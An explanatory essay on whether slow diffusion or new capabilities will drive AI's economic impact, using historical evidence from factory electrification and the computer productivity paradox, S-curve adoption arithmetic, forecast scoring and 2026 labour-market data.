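# Will slow adoption or new capabilities shape the next decade of AI? Past technologies, past forecasts, and the claim that all jobs will soon go

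## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human intelligence, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or reading an X-ray. Most people first encountered it after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request. Programs that produce text, images or computer code in this way are called generative AI. Most economists and computer scientists expect them to change work a good deal, but disagree about when this will happen and what sets the pace.

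The dispute is about whether capability or diffusion will do more to shape the next decade of AI. Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy as more firms adopt it and then use it for more of their work. Forecasters who emphasize diffusion expect a long diffusion lag, the time between a technology being able to do something useful and its effect showing in output or employment. Electric motors and computers both had lags of decades. Forecasters who emphasize capability expect jumps in which tasks go from impossible to routine within months, and they expect firms to follow quickly because the savings are so large. The most extreme of them expect all jobs to disappear.

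As of December 2026, there is evidence for both sides. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and in November the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with the help of AI. The labour market, however, is flat rather than collapsing. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment stood at 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. That drop makes the market look a little better than it is, because the labour force shrank by about a million over the year and the number of people with jobs fell by some 120,000.

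Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement (work lost by people because a machine now does it). But it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers the same age. The most exposed occupations are those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both results can hold, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a different kind of job widens the employment gap without adding to unemployment.

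### From a working method to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk at the World Bank, Arvind Narayanan divided the path from invention to effect into four stages and followed one product, the AI code editor, along it. The talk drew on an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton.

First, a method works. In this case it is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to continue any passage, including computer code. Researchers track this stage with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Next, a company turns the method into a product. It builds the model into the program in which engineers write software, so that the model can read the project's files and propose changes for the engineer to accept or reject. The right measure at this stage is an uplift study, which compares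 the work of people who have the tool with the work of people who don't. Then people adopt the product. Narayanan's example is individuals who make simple apps with AI, and surveys count them. Finally, habits, firms and rules adapt to the tool. For the code editor, Narayanan imagined extreme personalisation, with software made for one user because making it costs next to nothing. We should expect economic statistics such as labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, to move much only at this last stage.

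Each stage is slowed by something different. Researchers concentrate on the same few methods. A model that does well on a test may still be too unreliable to sell as a product. Narayanan noted that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Users need time to learn, and then organisations, laws and norms have to change, which no single user can speed up.

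Much of the disagreement over whether AI is spreading fast comes from people measuring different stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained that commentators confuse deployment with diffusion. Deployment can put a capability within reach of hundreds of millions of people overnight, while diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

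Adoption, the first use of a technology by a person or firm, also differs from intensity of use, the share of an adopter's work done with it. Narayanan's talk cited early figures showing that about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity range is a quarter of the hours range, so the estimate assumes that an hour with AI yields about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in 40 percent of work hours, to match the adoption figure, would raise productivity by 10 percent. The estimated gain was less than a tenth of that because people used AI for so few of their work hours.

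RAND, an American research organisation, published a coarser version of the scheme. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separated the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effect on productivity or jobs. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They pointed out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because they are predicting different events. They also warned against assuming that the gaps between stages will be as long as in the past. Software reaches customers through the internet almost at once, and a capable enough AI system might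 help to install itself and adapt to each firm's habits, which an electric motor could not do.

### The adoption curve

The share of possible users who have taken up a technology usually follows an S-shape over time: slow, then steep, then slow again as the last holdouts come in. The standard formula is

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where s is the share at time t, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. To find how long the main part of the climb takes, solve for t. The share is 10 percent when k(t − m) = −ln 9 and 90 percent when k(t − m) = +ln 9, so the time between the two is 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k years. With k = 0.2 that is 22 years. With k = 0.6 it is a little over 7.

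Early growth on this curve is close to exponential, which makes it easy to overestimate or underestimate. The share initially grows by about 22 percent a year at k = 0.2 and about 82 percent at k = 0.6. Both rates look explosive on a chart of new users, yet at the slower one the share still takes 12 years to rise from 1 percent to 10. The share rises fastest at the halfway mark, by k/4 a year, which is 5 percentage points in the slow case and 15 in the fast one.

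The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology. A technology that stalls at 30 percent adoption looks the same in its early years as one that reaches 100 percent. Adoption and intensity of use also follow separate curves, and intensity usually rises later.

### Two thought experiments

The dispute is about whether slow adoption or new capabilities will do more to shape AI's economic effects over the next decade. Two hypothetical questions make the disagreement concrete. If capabilities froze today, would most of the decade's economic change still arrive? If capabilities jumped while adoption kept its present pace, would 2036 look much different? Someone who thinks diffusion lags will dominate would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while someone who thinks new capabilities will dominate would answer the reverse.

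The Effective Altruism Forum post *how much benefit does a pause pace cost us* describes a freeze in AI capabilities. In that scenario, everyone gets models at the level of Fable and Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026, and nobody trains anything stronger apart from small yearly updates. Firms can still improve the software around the models, cut the cost of running them, and build new workflows or companies. The question is how much the freeze would reduce growth in gross domestic product over one year, five years and longer, and people who have thought about it disagree sharply.

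Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that we should expect them to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, replied that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear after a total stall. In Bricken's scenario, most of the change would come from diffusion, the spread of what already exists, so on his view change can be limited by diffusion and still be fast.

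Patel argued that big companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models could not learn on the job. A human editor picks up a client's taste over months, while a model retains nothing from a session after it ends. If that is right, part of what looks like slow adoption is due to a missing capability, and adding it would cause a burst of adoption that a curve fitted to earlier years would not predict. Patel expected such a jump once models could learn continuously.

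Narayanan and Kapoor take one of the firmest positions on the second question. In their guide, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They argue that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count as evidence against their view, because the obstacles lie in institutions and regulation rather than in the AI systems. In a footnote, they allow that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems design better successors.

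The disagreement is over whether a new capability starts from the level of adoption the old one has reached, and the second thought experiment depends on the answer. Suppose a use of AI has reached 10 percent of its market in 2026 and spreads at the slow speed, k = 0.2, so that it reaches 45 percent by 2036. A much better model then arrives in 2027. If it fits into the tools firms already have, it also reaches 45 percent by 2036. If firms must reorganise from scratch to use it, it starts a new curve at, say, 1 percent and reaches only about 6 percent by 2036, though at the fast speed, k = 0.6, it would reach 69 percent. A better model inside the same code editor plainly keeps the existing adoption. One that makes the engineering department unnecessary probably doesn't, at least in firms that already have such a department.

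### Alarmed, patient and excited

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the prominent views on AI and work into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient expect AI to displace some work and assist with the rest, but over several decades at least. The excited expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it eliminates, partly because people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, and partly because people with more money will spend it on things they want a human to do.

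In Tawil's account, two questions divide them. The first is how fast AI will progress and how much barriers to adoption will hold it back. The second is how strongly and quickly AI will create new jobs. The alarmed disagree with the patient on the first and with the excited on the second. Someone could be patient about the next ten years and alarmed about the ten after that.

Tawil's first question combines two questions that the thought experiments separate. Some people who expect slow change doubt that current methods will ever do complex work at a human level. Others, whom Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics, accept rapid technical progress and doubt only that the economy will change as quickly. A jump in capabilities would refute the first view but not the second.

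Both camps could cite accurate figures on AI capability because the results depended on the test. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges in March 2026 rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take several days, the best system that month matched the human standard on 4.17 percent of projects.

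### How to score a forecast

Anyone can check a forecast that gives a date, a quantity and a condition. The condition is what the forecast assumes, for instance that there is no war or that AI progress continues. If the condition is not met, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Bricken's forecast of five years and Patel's of a quarter both applied only if AI progress stalled. It did not, so neither can be tested.

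Patel also made forecasts that can be scored, giving each even odds. One was that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. This can be checked by whether the tax return is filed. No comparable event would settle "AI will transform the economy", and no outcome could disprove "could displace half of all entry-level jobs", because of the word "could". A forecast of change "over decades" is better, but it can't be checked for a long time.

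The wording of a question can change a forecast more than evidence does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which is much the same event.

The usual measure for forecasts that carry a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. An even bet scores 0.25 either way, so one of Patel's bets is almost no evidence of Patel's judgment. It takes dozens of resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and nobody has that many about the end of work.

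A long-range forecast can be tested early if the forecaster accepts a growth curve. Suppose AI does 10 percent of some kind of work in 2026 and a forecaster expects 99 percent by 2036. On the S-curve, that requires a growth rate k of about 0.68, which puts the share at 18 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028. If the share in 2028 is 12 percent, the forecaster has to give up the date or explain what will make growth speed up later.

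## Electric power in factories, 1880s to 1930s

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's company began selling electric current in 1882, and factories probably ran their first machines on electric motors a year later. But productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. The Stanford economist Paul David made the case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article that tried to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for the economy. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) By 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written after David's death. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of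 the 1990 article, David remarked that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere but in the economic statistics.

The best figures, used in the table below, come from *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a 1982 report by the energy analyst Warren Devine. The power shares are shares of the horsepower installed to drive machinery. Water wheels, steam turbines and internal combustion engines made up the rest.

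| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Electric motors grew from a twentieth of factory power in 1899 to more than half in 1919, while output per hour kept rising at roughly its old pace of 1.3 percent a year. Over the next ten years output per hour rose 72 percent, as factories made 64 percent more goods with about 5 percent fewer hours of work.

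Electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5 to 78 percent in thirty years. On the S-curve introduced earlier, that implies a speed k of about 0.14, slower than the slow case of 0.2. The share passed 10 percent around 1903 and had reached only 86 percent by 1939.

### From shafts to single motors

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts ran from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, described the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop work in a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the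 whole factory. Fire spread between storeys through the ceiling holes that the belts passed through. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

The first electric factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old steam engines and connected them to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained a cheaper source of power, because wires could bring current from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. A few plants kept this arrangement for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

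In the 1890s engineers began to break up the long shafts. Each group of machines got its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now run one shop overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Firms that switched typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal.

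Finally, manufacturers took the shafts down and put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and single-storey factories laid out along the flow of production became practical. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

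The direct savings on power were too small to justify much rebuilding. Devine put the cost of driving machinery at less than a tenth of production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth. At a twentieth, halving it would cut production cost by only 2.5 percent. But in 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 25 percent gain in output cuts the cost of buildings, machines and labour per item by a fifth. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so his figure may be generous, but several manufacturers reported similar gains.

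The horsepower shares in the table don't show this difference between replacing an engine and rebuilding a factory. A motor that turns an old line shaft counts the same as an equally powerful motor built into a lathe. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Some of the rise from 53 to 78 percent in the 1920s therefore reflects extra motor capacity rather than more work done by electricity.

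### Why the old plants stayed

A factory owner with a working steam plant has already paid for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam factory costs $100 a day to run and an electric one costs $80, but paying for a new building and machines adds $30 a day. The owner keeps the steam factory, because switching would raise the daily cost from $100 to $110. A newcomer has to pay the extra $30 for either kind, so they build an electric factory for $110 a day rather than a steam one for $130. The electric factory is cheaper to run in both cases, but electric power spreads only as fast as firms build new factories or old ones wear out.

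Devine's horsepower figures fit this account. Steam engines driving machinery directly had a capacity of 8.0 million horsepower in 1899, 12.0 million in 1909 and 11.5 million in 1919. During those twenty years, American manufacturers mostly added electric motors while keeping their steam engines. They did not scrap engines on a large scale until the 1920s, and capacity fell to 6.9 million horsepower by 1929.

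Electricity also became much cheaper to buy. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, dated the real momentum of electrification to 1914–1917, when regional power companies' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation. Large steam turbines had cut the cost of generation, and alternating current let one big station serve a wide area. State regulation helped by freeing power companies from most control by city governments, which made it easier for them to raise money and merge small networks into large ones. Factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it.

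Purchased power mattered most to firms that had never owned an engine. Many small manufacturers had rented space in large buildings where the rent included power from a turning shaft, and a power company could now sell them electricity directly. Some suppliers also provided technical help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and send engineers to install them at no charge.

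The 1920s brought a boom in factory building, so many more firms were in the newcomer's position. They also had a new reason to use less labour. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass migration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to the general price level, than a decade earlier.

### How much of the delay was reorganisation?

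Factories took forty years to make full use of electric motors, partly because managers were slow to see what motors were for, as is often said, but also because the technology was unfinished for much of that time. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, although Crocker's figures had been in print since 1901. But before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. Westinghouse began selling the alternating-current motor, which was simpler and cheaper than the older kind, in 1892, but nobody could vary its speed without hurting its performance, and many machines needed several speeds. In 1901 manufacturers did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

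Cost held motors back too. Where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs, according to *How They Won the Market*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW. Motors had to offer something steam could not easily provide, so printers and textile mills, which needed cleanliness and steady speed, bought them early.

The length of the lag therefore depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats the light bulb and the first power station as the breakthrough but dates the first usable product to 1896, when a line began carrying power from Niagara Falls. Electric motors reached half of factory power in about 1918. That was about 36 years after Edison's first station and 22 years after the Niagara line.

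Nobody has worked out exactly how much of the delay each cause explains. High prices and equipment that was still being developed seem to explain most of it in the first two decades, but less after about 1905, when good motors were on sale and many large firms generated their own current. Most firms that still didn't rebuild had serviceable factories, and the war may have held back investment after 1914. Once cheap power, suitable machines and a building boom coincided, the reorganisation took about ten years.

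Other countries offer a rough comparison because they adopted the same technology later. Britain was slow to build large power networks. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s, British factories had caught up with American ones in using electric power. Japan switched faster still, and by 1930 its switch was more complete than America's. Many small Japanese workshops had never had steam engines, so they had no old equipment to replace when they bought electric motors. David and Wright concluded that follower countries can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. The comparison also suggests that much of the American lag was the time it took to develop and prove the system, which later adopters did not have to repeat.

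Electric motors alone did not guarantee a productivity surge. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. In Britain the rate rose from 0.6 percent before the First World War to only 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attributed part of the gap to America's labour market, where employers had long been used to paying high wages and could hire large numbers of high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly.

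Whether electricity caused the American surge at all is also disputed. David and Wright pointed out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. They also found that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. According to the online summary *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David's 1990 article linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. This link is a correlation, and industries that were building new factories anyway would have bought more motors.

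Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) disagreed in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They built new productivity estimates for 1899 to 1941 and concluded that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity did not drive growth. They credited an American system of innovation in which new firms and methods readily displaced old ones. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since David and Wright's explanation also relied on new factories, high wages and methods such as Henry Ford's assembly line. But if Bakker and colleagues are right, we can learn less from the 1920s about how long electricity took to raise productivity, because much of the growth had other causes.

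### How typical the case is

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that any such technology needs large complementary investments, such as new plant, skills and forms of organisation, before it pays off. These typically take decades, and David stressed that success is not guaranteed. He also coined "technological presbyopia" for the habit of seeing the distant future clearly and the obstacles just ahead poorly. Sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation have little in common, and one or two cases can't settle what is typical.

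The widest comparison, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

Comin and Hobijn's 45 years is the average time from a technology's invention to the point when a country starts using it. The average includes poor countries that got a technology generations late, and it does not measure how long firms inside a country took to follow the first user. In the formula for the S-curve, the lag affects when the curve begins, while k describes how steeply it climbs. The first American factory to use an electric motor did so about a year after current went on sale, but motors took another 35 years to supply half of factory power.

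Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how widely people then used them. A shorter adoption lag is therefore weak evidence that people will use a technology quickly and thoroughly.

Some figures for the United States do show newer technologies spreading faster within one country. Esposito and Zhang measured the time from the first usable product until roughly two fifths of households had each technology. Electric service took 26 years, the personal computer 22 and the internet five. The internet had a large head start because many homes already had a computer and a telephone line. A factory owner in 1900 who wanted unit drive needed new wiring, new machines and often a new building.

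Esposito and Zhang also found that the wait between breakthrough and usable product shortened, from 14 years for electricity to six each for computing and AI. The AI figure is debatable because they date the breakthrough to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and the first usable product to GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that few people outside research ever used. If we count ChatGPT as the first usable product, the wait was ten years, shorter than electricity's but longer than the personal computer's.

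## Computers and the delayed productivity gains

Computers, like electric motors, brought a surge in productivity only after a long wait. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, a central processor on a single chip, in 1971. Ready-made personal computers reached shops in 1977, and the IBM PC, which became the office standard, followed in 1981. In surveys that Esposito and Zhang compiled, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. If we assume every worker would eventually have used one, the climb from 1984 to 1993 implies a speed k of about 0.10 on the S-curve, slower than the 0.14 of electric motors in factories.

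In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox, and growth rates in American output per hour support his observation.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 1.3% |
| 1979–1990 | 1.2% |
| 1990–1997 | 1.3% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.2% |
| 2004–2015 | 1.3% |

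The first three rows are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for private business, as measured in 1999. The last two come from *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017). The periods overlap because growth picked up gradually. The Bureau's later yearly figures put it at 0.7 percent in 1994, 2.1 percent in 1996 and 3.8 percent in 1999. It peaked at 4.3 percent in 2002 and fell to 1.1 percent by 2006. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) noted that many people already believed businesses had finally learned to use their computers, though the data did not yet show faster growth.

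Output per hour grew 3.2 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent for nine years, which left it about 18 percent higher in 2004 than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its old rate. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) discusses the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who points out that the surge lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. Frey blames institutions, including regulation and a decline in the formation and growth of new firms. European companies could buy the same machines, so owning computers was not enough to produce the surge.

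### How much of the surge came from computers

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much computers contributed to productivity growth. They split growth in output per hour into the effect of giving workers more equipment and a remainder, which they treat as greater efficiency. Computers contribute to both, since an insurer that buys them gives its staff more equipment, and the makers of chips and computers became far more efficient.

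Productivity grew 1.04 percentage points a year faster in 1996–1999 than in 1991–1995, according to a breakdown that the San Francisco Fed took from Oliner and Sichel's later work. Firms' use of more information technology contributed 0.45 points, and greater efficiency in making that technology contributed 0.37. Together they explain about four fifths of the acceleration. Efficiency gains in the rest of the economy added 0.30, and other factors subtracted 0.10. The 0.37 points came from within the industry that made the computers. That gain required customers, but it did not require insurers or hospitals to reorganise their work.

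Another explanation for the Solow paradox is that firms in 1987 owned little computing power. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) estimated that computer hardware added 0.46 points a year to economic growth in the late 1990s, more than five times its earlier contribution. That earlier contribution must have been under a tenth of a point, too small to notice in growth figures that can move by a point or two from year to year. The price of a given amount of computing power fell by nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, or more than 60 percent over the three years.

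Part of the delay in productivity gains was a wait for better and cheaper machines, which is a matter of capability rather than adoption. An office PC of 1981 could do little of what a later, networked one could. The internet opened to commerce only in 1995, shortly before productivity growth picked up. Counting the whole period from 1981 as slow adoption of a finished technology therefore exaggerates how slow firms were.

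The years of fastest productivity growth are harder to credit to new computers. Investment in information technology collapsed after 2000, yet productivity grew fastest in 2002. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) concluded that information technology was central to the revival of 1995–2000 and played a smaller but still significant part afterwards, when firms under pressure to restore profits restructured and cut costs.

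### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that the paradox is partly a measurement problem. Much of the investment that complements a general-purpose technology goes into intangibles, such as new procedures and staff training. Statisticians count a new delivery van as output when it is built and as capital once a firm uses it, but they mostly don't count a redesigned ordering system as either.

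One of their examples is a company that teaches its customers to order online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wholesaler's staff work 10,000 hours a year and produce $1,000,000 of output, or $100 an hour. In years 2 and 3 they spend 1,000 of these hours each year writing the software, changing procedures and training customers. The new system costs the firm $200,000 in lost output over the two years, and from year 4 it earns a 15 percent return, or $30,000 a year.

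| Year | Hours spent building | Recorded output | Recorded productivity | Productivity with the system counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | $900,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $900,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | $1,030,000 | 103 | 100 |

The last column counts the system as output while the staff build it and as capital once the firm uses it. The extra $30,000 in year 4 is then the return on an asset, as it would be with a van, and the firm is exactly as efficient as before. But the recorded figure falls by 10 percent, stays there for a year and then rises by 14 percent, which looks like a J on a chart. In practice, firms hope that a project will earn more than it costs. If it does, part of the later rise is real.

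For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derived the error in total factor productivity growth:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the value to the firm of a dollar of recorded investment, including the unrecorded work that goes with it. zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. If λ/z is 3, recorded investment is 2 percent of output, and investment grows by 20 percent a year while the stock grows by 10, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the stock still grows by 10, measured growth is too high by 0.2 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep building new processes.

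Nobody records λ/z, so the paper infers it from share prices by comparing a firm's market value with the assets on its books. This works only if investors value firms correctly. Market value can also exceed the value of those assets because the firm has little competition or because of a bubble.

In a revised version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that adjusted total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap grew because firms were still building software-related processes quickly. By these estimates, the overshoot had not yet made up for the dip. The gap widened by only about 0.3 points a year after 2004, far too little to explain a slowdown of 1.9 points.

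Oliner and colleagues also found that counting intangible investment makes the productivity gains of 1995–2000 look larger and those after 2000 look smaller. This fits the J-curve, because firms were building new processes during the boom and benefiting from them afterwards.

### A timetable for AI?

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated the length of the J-curve from American industry data in a July 2026 research note (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Investment in information and communications technology was associated with slightly slower productivity growth for the first four years and had no clear effect for the next four. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

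The 0.6 is the effect of raising the technology's share of an industry's capital stock by one percentage point, as Zhao Ying (2026) explained in the Chinese article *The Lag from Innovation to Productivity Boom*. It does not measure a gain for the whole economy. An industry would gain more the more it invested in the technology, and nothing if it did not invest.

Peng attributed the delay to three things. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s. Networks were of little use until enough people had joined them. The largest obstacle was reorganisation. For each dollar spent on hardware, firms needed to invest at least $1.70 in intangibles, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest, nearly 60 cents, in reorganising people's work. Firms did not increase their spending on reorganisation much until the mid-1990s. The biggest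 gains went to the industries that invested most in redesigning their work, rather than to the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the IBM PC's in 1981, the gains from AI should become visible around 2030 and peak around 2034, but this method fails for the PC itself. It puts the PC's first clear gains in 1989 and the peak in 1993, yet the economy's productivity grew by only 0.7 percent in 1994. Peng counts from when an industry invests, and industries went on investing for two decades, so no single launch date works for all of them. The surge actually began about 14 years after the IBM PC's launch, and the same interval from 2022 gives 2036, six years later than the 2030 estimate.

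The eight-year estimate also rests on one family of technologies, which improved enormously over that period. It therefore can't separate the time firms needed to reorganise from the time they spent waiting for technology worth reorganising around. Gains from AI could come faster because its prices are falling more quickly than the PC's did, and because a firm can benefit from it without waiting for other firms to join a network. They could also come more slowly, because Goldman's figures show spending on reorganisation growing more slowly than it did at the same stage of computer adoption, even though investment in hardware is growing faster.

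Even that comparison is unreliable, because firms usually record the cost of reorganising as an ordinary expense. An Atlanta Fed survey implied about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. Semafor reported in the spring that Goldman economists thought such spending was comparable to spending on data centres and other infrastructure, which they expected to reach about $700 billion that year.

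An earlier Goldman Sachs rule was based on adoption instead of elapsed time. It held that past technologies raised productivity once about half of the affected businesses used them. According to Esposito and Zhang, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, but only 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI by October. The threshold is therefore very close if we count workers, but some way off if we count businesses. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to devise the J-curve, thinks the gains have already begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that he saw the American economy moving into the "harvest phase", when earlier investment pays off.

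### New firms and old ones

When factories electrified, firms without a steam plant had the most reason to build a new kind of factory. Esposito and Zhang looked for a similar division between firms in the computer age, but in jobs rather than productivity. Using census records, they compared American firms that already had employees before 1978 with those that first hired in 1978 or later. By 1998 the newer firms had 45.7 million jobs, or 42 percent of the total, while the older ones had 5.7 million fewer than at the start. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of about 1 million a year.

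These numbers reflect ordinary business turnover as well as the effect of computers. Restaurants and builders open and close in any era, so we would expect a large share for firms under 21 years old even without a new technology. We would need the same figure for a period without a major new technology to separate the two, and the paper doesn't include one. Esposito and Zhang accept that their accounting doesn't identify an effect of technology.

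One analysis compared 84 industries by how many automation patents of the 1980s applied to their employees' work. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, employment at older firms had fallen behind by 5.0 percent of the industry's 1978 employment (standard error 1.8), and newer firms had made up only 0.8 points. By 1998, older firms were 9.4 points behind and newer firms 5.9 points ahead. Older firms in exposed industries therefore seem to have shrunk first, with new firms filling part of the gap later.

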